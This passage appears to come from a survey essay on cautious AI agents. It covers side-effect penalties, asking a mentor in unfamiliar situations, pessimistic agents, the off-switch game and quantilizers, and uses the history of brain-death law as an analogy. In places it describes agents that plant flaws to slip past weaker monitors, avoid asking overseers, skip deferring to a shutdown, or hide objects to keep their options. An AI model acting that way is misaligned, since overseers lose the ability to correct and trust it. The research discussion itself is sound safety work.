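*Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) later used SafeLife's side-effect signal to train a separate virtual safety agent, meant to carry over to other tasks. *Anticipatory Planning* (2023) applied similar reasoning to a robot that sorts blocks. A planner that considered only the current task moved an obstructing block onto the blue area, which was needed for the next task. A planner that also estimated the effort of future tasks put the block elsewhere, although this took slightly more effort at first.

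### Penalties for language-model agents

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the method to agents built on language models. In place of auxiliary goals, it uses overseers, which can be weaker models, to score each possible action. The penalty for an action is the total difference between its scores and those of a cautious baseline action. This avoids calculating what the agent could achieve for each goal.

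Their method also adjusts the weight of the penalty as the agent works:

new λ = old λ + η × (violations in this step − target rate)

With η at 0.1 and a target of 10%, one violation raises λ by 0.09 and each clean step lowers it by 0.01. Nine clean steps cancel one violation, so the violation rate settles near one in ten.

They tested this on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games in which players can often gain by lying, stealing or hurting others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored its options for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The baseline was whichever available action involved the fewest violations. In one game, over ten runs of 100 steps, the results were:

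| Setting | Avoidable violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The loosest target removed about two fifths of the violations with no apparent loss of reward, while the strictest reduced reward by about a quarter. In a separate test on programming tasks, weaker models also limited how often a stronger agent's deliberately planted flaws went undetected.

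The rates in the game depend on Claude Sonnet 4.5's judgement of what counts as a violation. The method also needs feedback after each step on whether something went wrong. A woman with an undefined preference about letters in her mother's style couldn't provide that feedback, because she doesn't know whether sending one would be a violation. Overman and Bayati say the method is also less suited to very rare disasters, since it controls only an average.

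### Can a penalty ignore values?

The overseers in MACHIAVELLI judge honesty and harm, so this penalty takes values into account, as Armstrong had argued such penalties should. In *AI, learn to be conservative, then learn to be less so*, he calls the earlier methods "syntactic" because they are essentially formulas for not moving too far from a baseline. He wants a "semantic" method that identifies which side effects are bad and how bad they are. The sushi and vase environments are nearly the same physically, with an object on a belt that will soon be gone. We want the agent to leave the sushi and save the vase because it's good for people to eat the food they order and bad for vases to smash for no reason.

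Krakovna largely agrees. On AXRP, she said that an impact measure probably can't be both useful and independent of human values, a point she credits to Rohin Shah. She mentioned Armstrong's example of an agent that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Nobody minds if the water is ordinary, but the spill may matter a great deal if the water is special in some way, and the agent can't know which is the case without knowing something about what people want.

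Krakovna would bring in human preferences through the agent's description of the world. A description that tracked every air molecule would make every action irreversible, so she wants one as coarse as possible that still captures the differences people care about. Designers could also give more weight to the future tasks that matter most to people. She isn't certain why they shouldn't simply teach the agent people's values instead, but thinks a separate penalty might make the agent's reward easier for people to understand.

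Armstrong proposes that the agent learn caution from what usually happens. Researchers would build many simulated worlds like the sushi and vase environments, with people in them who are getting on reasonably well. The agent would learn that people often eat the sushi they order and that precious vases rarely end up on dangerous belts. It would then do its tasks without disturbing these patterns.

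He expects this agent to be far too conservative at first. An AI surgeon that had learned how much pain patients usually feel after an operation might hurt its patients to keep their pain at that level. The second stage would therefore make the agent less cautious while keeping as much of the good behaviour as possible. The post is a proposal without results, and it doesn't explain how the agent would learn which patterns to give up. That is the harder part, because less pain after surgery and fewer meals for customers are both departures from what is typical. The agent also can't rely on typical behaviour in a situation that has never occurred.

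### Small changes and undefined preferences

The size of a physical change is a poor guide to whether it will leave someone's preferences undefined. Suppose a household assistant is penalized for changes in its ability to achieve auxiliary goals such as cooking, cleaning and keeping appointments. Printing one generated letter and leaving it on the woman's desk doesn't affect that ability, so the penalty is close to zero, even though she doesn't know whether she wants the letter. Clearing out her cellar after a burst pipe has ruined everything in it makes a huge number of arrangements impossible, but she has no doubt that she wants it done. Armstrong's avoidance rule would treat these cases differently because it depends on whether the usual connotations of a value still occur together, which a count of lost options can't detect.

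A designer could make the penalty apply to the letter by adding an auxiliary goal, such as being able to offer her a life in which she has never read one. The assistant would permanently lose that ability once she read the first letter. But the designer would have to anticipate the problem, and adding such a goal for every new experience would penalize an unfamiliar novel in the same way.

Keeping options open, as Kanwal and Tran suggest, is still useful when a preference is undefined. Turner and colleagues assume there is a correct goal that the designers failed to write down, but there may be no such goal if the user's values don't yet settle the question. An assistant that keeps many goals achievable can still serve whichever preference she eventually forms. For example, it could keep her mother's correspondence safe without sending her anything generated from it.

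However, these methods protect the agent's abilities, which may differ from the user's. If an assistant gradually took over writing all of a user's letters and making all her decisions, it could remain able to do anything she asked while she became less able to work out what to ask for.

The baseline also affects whether the agent leaves the decision to her. Krakovna warns that an agent with an incentive to interfere might try to control its surroundings so that people can't eliminate options. If the woman decided to burn her mother's letters, an agent with the starting state as its baseline would have a reason to hide the box. With either inaction baseline, it would let her burn them, because they would have burned even if it had done nothing.

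## Agents that stop and ask in unfamiliar situations

A side-effect penalty is meant to keep an agent harmless without telling it what people want. Another option is for the agent to notice when it is in an unfamiliar situation and ask. Benjamin Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* sets out a research agenda based on this idea.

Plaut's example is a robot that learned to make coffee on a clear counter and then finds a vase there. Breaking the vase could be good, bad or neutral, and all three possibilities fit the robot's training. As with side effects, its designers can't cover every object in advance. There would be too few people to watch the robot all the time, and they would often react too slowly. Plaut wants the robot to recognise that the situation is new, ask for help, and do something safe (perhaps nothing) until help arrives.

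Plaut's theorems and experiments, like this example, deal with unknown preferences.

### Asking when no answered case is close

Suppose an agent helps a clinic decide which spots on X-rays need a biopsy, and it looks only at their size. It asks a doctor whenever a new spot differs in size by more than 0.5 mm from every spot the doctor has already judged.

| New spot | Nearest answered case | What the agent does |
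|---|---|---|
| 3.0 mm | None | Asks, and the doctor decides against a biopsy |
| 3.3 mm | 3.0 mm | Decides against a biopsy without asking |
| 6.0 mm | 3.0 mm | Asks, and the doctor orders a biopsy |
| 5.7 mm | 6.0 mm | Orders a biopsy without asking |
| 4.5 mm | 3.0 mm and 6.0 mm | Asks |

If spots range from 0 to 10 mm in size, the agent will ask at most 20 questions, however many patients it sees, because any two spots it asks about differ in size by more than 0.5 mm.

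Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that a more careful version of this rule can keep an agent safe. They define a catastrophe as any irreparable harm. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of its chances at each step. An agent that is 99.9% safe at every step has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 steps, so a low average error rate isn't enough.

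The agent can ask a mentor, who has a fixed policy with an action for every situation. The agent never observes how dangerous an action was, because in real life people see only whether a catastrophe happened. Its regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's, so an agent with no regret is still as likely to cause a catastrophe as its mentor, even if the mentor is reckless.

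The central assumption is local generalisation, which limits how much can go wrong when the agent reuses an answer. If m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, and μ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, then:

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

With L at 0.02 per millimetre, using the answer for the 3.0 mm spot on the 3.3 mm spot lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.006. The X-ray example comes from Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues' follow-up paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025). They point out that the assumption could fail for a description based on size alone if the risk jumped abruptly just above 3 mm. A better description would treat 3.0 mm and 3.1 mm spots as far apart.

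The agent needs some assumption of this kind. If it could learn only by trying things, it couldn't rule out that an untried action would be very good or disastrous. A mentor alone doesn't solve the problem. If the mentor's exact action were the only safe one in each situation, a single mistake would be fatal, and an agent that rarely asks for help couldn't be sure of avoiding one.

Even local generalisation alone isn't enough to avoid catastrophe. Suppose the possible situations form a line divided into 10,000 sections, each with its own safe action, and the agent learns nothing about the other sections from an answer in one. The agent faces a million situations and asks 1,000 questions, so it must guess in at least 9,000 sections. About 450,000 of its guesses will be wrong. With L at 1 and the line one unit long, the average mistake has only a 1 in 40,000 risk of causing catastrophe, but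 the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether is about 1 in 77,000, whereas the mentor would certainly have avoided it.

The positive result therefore also assumes that the mentor's policy comes from a known family of policies simple enough that an ordinary algorithm could learn it if mistakes were harmless. "Order a biopsy above a certain size" is such a policy, provided nobody can choose the cases precisely enough to trick the agent.

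The agent runs such an algorithm, which proposes an action and occasionally asks a question at random. The agent then looks for a nearby case in which the mentor chose that action. If it finds none, it asks the mentor. For example, if the algorithm proposed a biopsy for the 3.3 mm spot, the 3.0 mm case wouldn't count, because the doctor decided against a biopsy there. The ordinary algorithm makes few mistakes, and the distance check limits the harm from each one. As the number of steps grows, both the total regret and the share of steps with a question approach zero.

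### When actions can't be undone

The 2025 paper extends this result to agents whose actions determine which situations they face later, so it covers some distribution shift that agents cause themselves. The agent must earn reward as well as avoid disaster. In the paper's simplest example, one action leads permanently to Heaven and another permanently to Hell, and the agent has no information about which is which. Under some earlier definitions of success, an agent that went to Hell would still succeed, since every action there is equally good. Plaut and colleagues compare the agent with a mentor who starts in the same place and makes their own choices, so the reward an agent misses by going to Hell counts against it.

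They prove that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while its questions become rarer. If a situation has n dimensions, then over T steps both the lost reward and the number of questions grow roughly as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Ignoring constants and logarithms, this formula gives the following for a million steps:

| Dimensions | Share of steps with a question |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
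| 10 | 53% |
| 100 | 93% |

With ten dimensions, the share would fall to 10% only after about 10²² steps. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that starting with existing data could greatly reduce the number of questions. The agent also has to measure distances between situations perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and nobody has one.

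The theorem is still valuable because it shows that an agent can become self-sufficient without trying everything. But it assumes the mentor's policy stays fixed, so it doesn't cover an agent that changes what its mentor would say.

### Acting on the worst plausible world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that uses probabilities rather than distances. The agent assigns a probability to each model in a list of models of how the world might work. It takes the most probable models until their total probability exceeds a threshold β, then chooses the policy whose worst result among those models is best.

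Suppose it has four models and two plans, with these invented values:

| World model | Probability | New plan | Familiar plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| B | 30% | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| C | 8% | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| D | 2% | 0 | 0.5 |

An agent that maximised the average would choose the new plan, which averages 0.79, over the familiar plan, which averages 0.49. With β at 95%, the pessimistic agent considers A, B and C, and it chooses the familiar plan because that plan's worst value is 0.4, compared with 0.1 for the new plan. With β at 85%, it considers only A and B and chooses the new plan.

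Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it can hand control to a mentor. At each step it draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities. The mentor acts if it would do better in that world than the agent pessimistically expects to do itself, by more than a random margin. The mentor also acts if every plan has a worst-case value of zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and defers less and less.

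The main safety result is that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't be the first to cause any given event. For every event that has never happened, the agent's list includes a model that matches the real world exactly until the event happens and gives zero reward afterward. No observation before the event can rule this model out. If the agent's level of pessimism, β, is high enough, the agent always takes this model into account, so it avoids the event or lets the mentor act, even if its designers don't know what the event is.

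This is promising for undefined preferences, because nobody has to work out what a new situation would be worth. If the woman with her mother's letters has never received a generated letter, the agent would probably not be the first to send her one, so she wouldn't have to know how she felt about it.

But the theorem covers only events that a program with limited time and memory could recognise from the agent's history of actions and observations. This includes the agent sending a generated letter, but it may not include the agent putting someone in a situation where their values don't determine an answer, because that can happen without leaving any trace in what the agent observes. The protection also ends once the mentor has caused the event, even by accident.

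In practice, the method is also intractable except with very simple sets of models, and it can require a β very close to 1. The probability of failure is at most (1 − β) divided by the starting probability of the model in which the event ends all reward. If that starting probability is 0.1%, guaranteeing a failure probability of at most 1% requires a β of 99.999%.

A high β also does not make the agent imitate its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor picks heads or tails by flipping a fair coin. Heads earns a reward of 1 and tails earns ½. However pessimistic the agent is, it will choose heads more than half the time in the long run. This is sensible if the mentor was merely careless about reward. But someone might also flip a coin because their preference is undefined, and the agent would then replace their indecision with whichever option its reward happened to favour.

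### Leaving out the edge cases

Some years before these theorems, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues listed two related problems in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. One is how to train a system to detect cases that its training data don't settle and ask about them. The other is how to give it "conservative concepts", useful concepts that exclude highly atypical examples and edge cases.

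For the first problem, they retell an old story about a neural network trained to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. The photos showed all the Soviet tanks in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud, so the network learned to detect brightness instead. A method called KWIK learning ("knows what it knows") would avoid this mistake by keeping every hypothesis that fits the data and answering only when they all agree. For a bright picture of an American tank, the hypotheses about tank type and brightness would disagree, so the system would ask a person for the label.

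KWIK learning works only if one of its hypotheses is correct, and Taylor and colleagues knew of efficient versions only for simple sets of hypotheses. Many other methods for asking good questions fail when the system affects its own data, such as when the Soviets start disguising their tanks because they know about the detector.

Suppose one of the system's hypotheses is that the woman values her mother's phrasing, and another is that she values her mother's authorship. They imply different judgments about a generated letter, so the system asks her. If she says "yes, I suppose so" under pressure, the system discards the authorship hypothesis and never asks again. It cannot recover that hypothesis from the data, even if she later regrets her answer.

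A conservative concept of "letter from her mother" would avoid the question by covering only letters that her mother wrote and that have her mother's phrasing. An assistant asked to find more of the letters would then search the attic but wouldn't generate any. When preferences are undefined, this seems better than asking, at least as a first step.

Somebody still has to decide what makes an example atypical. The woman's last letter from her mother, dictated to a nurse in hospital, might be the most atypical one in the box and the one she values most.

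### Do current systems know when to ask?

Plaut reports experiments from 2025 and 2026 on whether AI systems can detect that they need help. One used CoinRun, the game in which agents learn to run to the right-hand end instead of getting the coin. The agent could hand control to a mentor for the rest of the level, and the researchers compared several rules for deciding when it should do so.

The sophisticated methods did badly, and some established detectors of unfamiliar inputs did no better than handing over at random at the start of a level. A small yellow coin in a new place is probably too subtle a change for them to detect. The best results came from two simple rules: handing over when the agent wasn't confident in any single move, and handing over with a fixed probability at every step.

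The second rule works because an agent that has missed the coin stays in the level longer. If the agent has a 1% chance of handing over at each step, it has an 18% chance of doing so within 20 steps but an 87% chance within 200. This helps only because running past the coin does no harm. Plaut acknowledges that if reaching the wrong goal killed the agent, the handover would often come too late.

He and his collaborators also tested 15 language models on multiple-choice questions. Models trained for chat gave poorly calibrated probabilities, so answers given a 90% probability weren't right 90% of the time. The probabilities still helped predict which answers were correct, and those from more capable models predicted this better.

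In another experiment, agents built on 12 language models were told they could quit a task. They had 144 tasks with simulated tools, and another language model scored the agents' safety and helpfulness, each from 0 to 3.

| Added instruction | Change in safety | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent may quit | +0.17 | −0.01 |
| The agent must quit in certain risky or unclear situations | +0.40 | −0.03 |

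This is a large gain for a few sentences of text. However, the experiment did not include a comparison with an instruction that only told agents to be careful, so quitting itself may not have caused the improvement. The experiment also used a single set of tasks.

Quitting is relevant to undefined preferences because it doesn't require an answer. However, none of these experiments tested undefined preferences, since the coin was the right goal and each multiple-choice question had a correct answer. A system could detect its own uncertainty very well in these tests and still be confident about the letters if it had learned from thousands of people who enjoyed similar letters.

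### What to do when the considerations conflict

An agent that detects a problem still needs a rule for what to do next. If it is confused about the facts, it can look for more information. But it may also understand a plan and find strong reasons both for and against it.

Suppose an assistant scores the plan of sending a generated letter at +8 for comfort and −6 for imitating a dead person. It would send the letter if it averaged the scores, which gives +1, but not if it went by the lowest score, −6. The more cautious lowest-score rule lets any single consideration block a plan, so it would also reject a visit to the dentist. A designer would have to set a threshold for how low a score must be to block a plan.

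The assistant could stop, show a person the arguments on each side, and store the person's verdict, giving it heavy weight in future decisions. This is a good way to correct an assistant that has misjudged what somebody wants. But if the person is as torn as the assistant, storing the verdict turns a momentary choice into a lasting rule.

### The off-switch game

An agent might also avoid asking because it expects an answer that conflicts with its objective. Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent probably would do this. He wants designers to make the agent uncertain about its own objective during training, so that it has a reason to ask.

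*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) gives a well-known argument for stopping to ask. A robot can act, switch itself off, or let a person decide whether to switch it off. Suppose the robot thinks its action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6 to the person. Acting is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows the value and switches the robot off when it is −6, deferring is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5 on average, so the robot defers.

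The philosopher Sven Neth argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) that this conclusion depends on the AI agent valuing learning and being certain to learn what people prefer. He argues that either assumption may be false.

An agent that considers only the worst case illustrates the first problem. Its worst case is −6 if it acts and 0 if it either switches off or defers. It gains nothing by deferring, and would switch itself off instead if deferring carried even a tiny penalty. Cohen and Hutter avoid this by using a randomly drawn world model, rather than the worst one, to decide when to defer.

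For the second, suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability p. Deferring is then worth 5 − 8p, which is less than 2 if p is above 37.5%. A robot that thought people made mistakes that often would act without asking.

Undefined preferences cause a more basic problem, because there may be no value for the robot to learn. If it assumes that a generated letter is worth either 10 or −6 to the woman, it expects to gain 3 by asking her. She will answer and the robot will record the gain, even though she had no preference for her answer to reveal.

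### When the mentor has no answer

In all of this work, asking helps because the mentor knows something the agent doesn't. The doctor can judge a 4.5 mm spot, and the vase's owner knows whether she likes it. But when the mentor's preference is undefined, asking may help create the answer, as in the experiments on bets.

Suppose 100 people are in the woman's position (the numbers are invented). 70 of them would say yes if asked whether they would like to hear their mother's voice in a letter again, but 20 would say yes if asked whether they would like a computer to write in their mother's name. At least 50 would therefore answer the two questions differently. An assistant that asks only one of the questions cannot know this, and a rule based on distance would then apply each person's answer to every similar letter without asking again.

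The theorems wouldn't reveal the problem either, because they define success by how closely the agent matches the mentor's policy, and here the mentor has no single policy to match. An agent could have almost no regret relative to the answers it received even if those answers resulted from how it worded its questions.

Letting the mentor answer "undecided" seems clearly better than forcing a yes or no. This could fit the mathematics, because "leave things as they are" can be one of the mentor's actions. The agent would then learn which situations leave the mentor undecided and could stop sending letters in all of them.

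Some cases would still be difficult. "Undecided" could mean that the woman needs another week or that no amount of thought would settle the matter, and the agent should probably ask again only in the first case. Doing nothing can also decide the question for her, for example if the company is about to delete its copy of her mother's correspondence. And undecided people can make up their minds later, whereas the theorems assume that an answer stays correct once given.

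An agent can also learn to hold back without a mentor. Plaut describes a 2026 result in which an agent either follows its usual policy or abstains, and gradually explores less familiar situations while limiting the harm from its mistakes. But it learns from the rewards it gets when it doesn't abstain. To find out how the woman felt about generated letters, it would have to send her some, and reading them might create her preference.

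Designers could avoid this by having the agent ask before the situation arises. Armstrong's rich man, who misjudges what he would want if he were poor, shows why such answers can be unreliable. Asking early is more useful for questions about the process of deciding. Before the woman has seen any samples, she may already know that she doesn't want to receive one while she is making up her mind. The agent can respect that even if she never decides about the letters. However, the agent has to foresee the situation to ask in time. If it asks only once it detects something unfamiliar, it may already have shown her the first page.

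The third possibility is to give the mentor more time. Taylor and colleagues discuss a system whose goal is to do what a trusted human would have done "given some time to think about it". Time should help with many unknown preferences, and it reduces the influence of how the question was first worded. Delay can do serious harm in an operating theatre but does little when the decision is about letters. If her preference is undefined, though, different ways of reflecting may lead to different answers. An assistant that recommends her reading, summarises her messages and reminds her of the offer every Monday would influence the answer it was waiting for. It would be safer for her to think it over without the assistant's help and raise the subject again herself if she wants to.

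## New technologies: what caution costs

An assistant loses very little by waiting while the woman thinks about the letters. Waiting does much more harm when people can't yet judge a technology that could save lives, as mechanical ventilators do.

### How ventilators unsettled the definition of death

For most of history, a dying person's heart, lungs and brain stopped working within a short time of each other. *Defining Death Anew* (Clinton, 2025) explains that the brain dies without blood, and that the heart and lungs fail without signals from the brain. So doctors never had to decide which of these failures was death. Ventilators can keep blood and oxygen moving after the brain has stopped, and by the 1960s hospitals had patients whose hearts were beating but who would never wake up or breathe unaided.

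Many people's preferences about these patients seem to have been undefined rather than changed. They wanted doctors to care for the living and families to bury the dead, but this didn't determine what should happen to someone with a working heart and no working brain. Others did have an answer. The strictest authorities in Orthodox Judaism and Islam reject brain death because it conflicts with their traditional teaching, according to *Challenges to Brain Death in Revising the Uniform Determination of Death Act* (Bernat, 2023).

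Robert Baker, a historian of medical ethics, calls it moral disruption when a technology undermines established norms without clearly providing new ones. The philosopher Philip Nickel has argued that the resulting uncertainty can itself be a harm, because people no longer know what they owe one another.

*A Definition of Irreversible Coma* (1968), the report of an ad hoc committee at Harvard Medical School, proposed irreversible coma as a new criterion for death. The signs included no brainstem reflexes, no unaided breathing and no electrical activity in the brain. The committee's reasons were largely practical, such as the burden on families and the shortage of hospital beds. At the time, doctors had no generally accepted way to take a living comatose patient off a ventilator, but under the new criterion they could declare the patient dead and then turn it off. Surgeons could also remove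 organs while blood was still flowing through them, which improved the recipient's chances.

Some surgeons had acted before the report came out. In May 1968, a team at the Medical College of Virginia removed the heart and kidneys of Bruce Tucker, a Black man who had suffered a brain haemorrhage after a fall. He had been in the hospital for about twenty hours, and his family hadn't consented. They sued for wrongful death, but the doctors won in 1972, when a court became the first in America to accept the new standard, by which Tucker had been dead when they operated.

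Kansas passed the first law recognising brain death in 1970, at the request of a transplant programme. Henry Beecher, the anaesthesiologist who had chaired the Harvard committee on brain death, opposed such laws because medicine was changing too fast. Loren Taylor, who drafted the Kansas law, thought doctors needed its protection. Both wanted medicine to advance but disagreed about whether an early law would help.

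Philosophers and doctors disagreed about how much of the brain had to fail for a patient to count as dead. One group would accept only the physical destruction of the whole brain. At the other extreme, Robert Veatch thought the permanent loss of consciousness was enough, even if the patient could still breathe. Elizabeth Linehan replied that treating a living person as a corpse is worse than the reverse, and that nobody could be sure a partly working brain had no consciousness. Most of the profession settled on the position in between, that the whole brain must stop functioning.

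This became the standard in the Uniform Determination of Death Act of 1980, a model law that lawyers drafted for the states with the support of the main medical and legal associations. Under the act, a person is dead if either their circulation and breathing or all functions of their entire brain have irreversibly stopped. The act is now law in 37 states.

### A rule without an agreed concept

The drafters avoided the question of what death is. The philosopher Richard Roelofs had distinguished the question of whether brain death is death from the question of whether we should treat it as death, and hospitals only needed to answer the second. This was a sensible way to handle an undefined case, and it worked well for decades. An AI system might also need only an agreed rule for what to do.

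Nobody knows how to extend such a rule when the facts change. Bernat, a neurologist who supports the idea of brain death but criticised the act from the start, describes several gaps in it. Up to half of the patients who pass the standard tests for brain death still have some function in the hypothalamus, which helps control hormones. Neurologists consider this unimportant, but the act requires "all functions of the entire brain" to have stopped.

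Another gap concerns the word "irreversible". In one kind of organ donation, doctors usually declare death about five minutes after the donor's circulation stops. The stop is permanent because nobody will try to restart circulation, but it could still be reversed. Under a literal reading of the act, these donors would be legally alive when surgeons remove their organs. Alexander Capron, who directed the staff of the presidential commission behind the act, later told Bernat that they had used the two words interchangeably and had meant "permanent".

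The act may also have relied on a mistake about biology. *The Enigma of Brain Death*, a commentary on Clinton's article, argues that the act's scientific basis was the belief that the body dies soon after the brain. It is now clear that biological life can continue for years. Bernat answers that machines are then sustaining the parts of an organism that no longer exists as a whole. Critics agree that death is the end of the organism as a whole, but think that in these cases it still exists as a whole.

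The Uniform Law Commission began trying to revise its Uniform Determination of Death Act in 2020. Its draft *Determination of Death Act* (2023) still had two alternative definitions of death. One kept the existing wording, while the other replaced the loss of all brain functions with permanent coma and the loss of certain functions. Angelus News reported that the US Catholic bishops opposed the change because it would allow doctors to declare people dead whose brains still partly worked. According to NYU Langone, a New York medical centre, a survey found patient groups and medical organisations deeply divided over whether doctors should need a family's consent to switch off a ventilator after declaring death. The commission paused its work in 2023 without an agreement.

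The model law came 12 years after the Harvard report, and 55 years after the report the experts still couldn't agree on how to revise the law. Doctors, lawyers and legislators made most of the decisions, and in Clinton's account families appear mainly when they go to court.

### What a rule against such cases would have cost

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ventilators save 300 of every 1,000 patients who can't breathe on their own and leave 20 in a state nobody knows how to judge. A system that refused to create such states would give up 300 lives to avoid 20 hard cases. Its designers couldn't easily save the 300 without creating the hard cases, because ventilators produce both outcomes by breathing for people who can't.

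We can write the cost of this kind of caution as:

cost = value of the best plan − value of the best plan that creates no situation people can't judge

Caution has no downside when a familiar plan is the best available. Its downside is greatest when the benefit comes from doing something nobody has done before, which is usually why people want a new technology.

How much a cautious system gives up also depends on how it recognises the situations it should avoid. A new vaccine is unfamiliar, but people can easily judge its result, a child who doesn't catch measles. A system that avoided everything unfamiliar would reject the vaccine as well as the ventilator. Less would be lost under Armstrong's rule, which penalises a situation only when the usual connotations of a value no longer occur together, but it would still have penalised the ventilator.

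When preferences are undefined, the formula lets us calculate what the system gives up by refusing, but not what it avoids. People can put a value on the 300 lives, but they may have no defined value for the 20 patients in between.

### Imperfect copies of people

Brain emulation is a hypothetical technology with far more at stake, whether people adopt it or hold back. An emulation would be a program that reproduces a particular person's brain closely enough to think and act as they do. An imperfect one might lose some of the person's memories or change their personality.

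In *Models of preferences in distant situations*, Armstrong suggested entirely avoiding a world of very lossy emulations of people, rather than working out what our preferences imply about it. Such emulations might seem similar to the original people even though they had lost everything valuable about human life.

Armstrong later gave more weight to the drawbacks of caution. Emulation could end death and perhaps most suffering, so he asked what we would give up in return. He asked whether we would accept losing our memories after a year if we could look them up as pictures and videos, and whether we would accept subtle manipulation of our personalities. He also imagined emulations having offspring that carried at most half of their parents' values, and asked how a democracy should treat them.

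Neither refusing nor accepting emulation is an obvious default, as a rough calculation shows. About 60 million people die each year. If emulation were ready now and could save all of them, deliberating for ten years would lead to 600 million preventable deaths. But if everyone became an emulation and this turned out not to be survival, 8 billion people would die. Counting only lives, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of that mistake by more than 7.5 percentage points.

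The calculation assumes that ten years of work could reveal a fact about survival, but for some imperfect copies there may be no such fact. Suppose an emulation of the woman has her habits and sense of humour but no memory of her mother. She could know everything about how the copy works and still be unable to say whether she would want to become it. Further research could reduce the technical risks without helping her decide.

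### Choosing unusual plans

Jessica Taylor's design for an AI system, the quantilizer, makes the trade-off between caution and invention easier to calculate. *New paper* (2015), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor then worked, summarises the idea. She started from the problem of unknown preferences. For example, a system that maximises its profit on the stock market might cause a crash because nobody told it not to.

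A quantilizer starts from a distribution of plans that people trust, such as those human engineers might carry out, weighted by how likely each one is. It ranks these plans by expected performance on its goal, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one of those at random according to their original weights. With q = 1, it imitates people. As q gets smaller, it behaves more like a system that always takes the highest-ranked plan.

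If the trusted distribution gives a plan the probability γ, the quantilizer chooses it with probability γ/q if the plan makes the cut, and 0 if it doesn't. (A plan on the borderline gets something in between.) No plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. As long as hidden costs are never negative, this gives:

expected cost for the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost for the trusted distribution

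Suppose a catastrophe costs 1 and the average cost of a trusted plan is 0.0001, or one catastrophe in 10,000 plans. Suppose also that each tenfold reduction in q makes the result better by 0.01. These numbers are invented, but the limits follow from Taylor's result:

| Fraction q | Limit on expected cost | Benefit | Guaranteed net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0 | −0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
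| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.03 | −0.07 |
| 0.000001 | 100 | 0.06 | −0.94 |

At q = 0.01 the limit is 0.01, so the chance of catastrophe is at most 1%. A one-in-a-million design needs q = 0.000001, which raises the limit to 100. The loss from a catastrophe is only 1, so a limit of 100 guarantees nothing. Because the loss can't exceed 1, the last result is −0.94 rather than about −100. At q = 0.000001, a net gain is guaranteed only if the benefit exceeds the loss from a catastrophe.

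Starting from safer plans would help, but for a one-in-a-million design to carry at most a 1% risk, no more than one in 100 million trusted plans could cause a catastrophe. To be 95% confident of this from experience alone, someone would have to observe about 300 million plans without a catastrophe.

The limit of 100 is a worst case, which the quantilizer reaches only if all the harmful plans rank near the top. If harm were unrelated to rank, the expected cost would stay at 0.0001 however small q was.

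But there are reasons to expect higher-scoring plans to be riskier. A plan can score extremely well because it exploits something the designers forgot, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) argues that a large enough search is bound to contain some plans like this. According to the paper, lowering q seems to improve performance while increasing risk, "until (possibly sudden) failure". Good results at q = 0.01 would therefore be weak evidence that q = 0.000001 is safe.

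Over a long project, moderately selective choices can also add up to extreme selection. If a quantilizer makes six decisions in a row and picks from the top tenth each time, some sequences of decisions become a million times as likely as they would be without this selection. MIRI notes Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

MIRI gives the example of a system that has to cure cancer. If lowering cancer rates by giving people another fatal disease is very rare in the trusted distribution, the quantilizer is unlikely to do it. This is the behaviour we want, but a completely new kind of cure would also be rare in the distribution. The quantilizer can't distinguish a brilliant rare plan from a terrible one if both score well.

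### When the guarantee holds

According to *When to use quantilization*, no strategy has a better guarantee than quantilization if the effects left out of the goal can only be harmful. If those effects could be either extremely good or extremely bad, only pure imitation is safe. Suppose half of all human plans have a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half a hidden harm of 100. Imitation does no harm on average, but a quantilizer might select only plans from the harmful half.

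Inventions that affect the whole future are likely to have large hidden effects, both good and bad. The post therefore suggests that quantilization is better suited to limited tasks, where doing somewhat better than a person is enough and everything important is reflected in either the goal or people's own behaviour. It calls for experiments and leaves open whether any important task meets these conditions.

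The method could also limit undefined cases if we assigned a cost of 1 to every plan that puts people in a situation they can't judge. If one trusted plan in 10,000 does this, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would do it in at most one plan in 100. Nobody would have to say how bad such situations are or even be able to recognise them, so this is more practical than a rule that requires the system to detect them.

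However, the protection depends on whose plans the quantilizer imitates. If it learned from inventors, and 5% of their plans created such situations, it could still choose those plans up to half the time at q = 0.1. A quantilizer that learned from people who rarely try anything new would be safer, but it would seldom produce anything we couldn't have made without it.

### Ways to lower the cost

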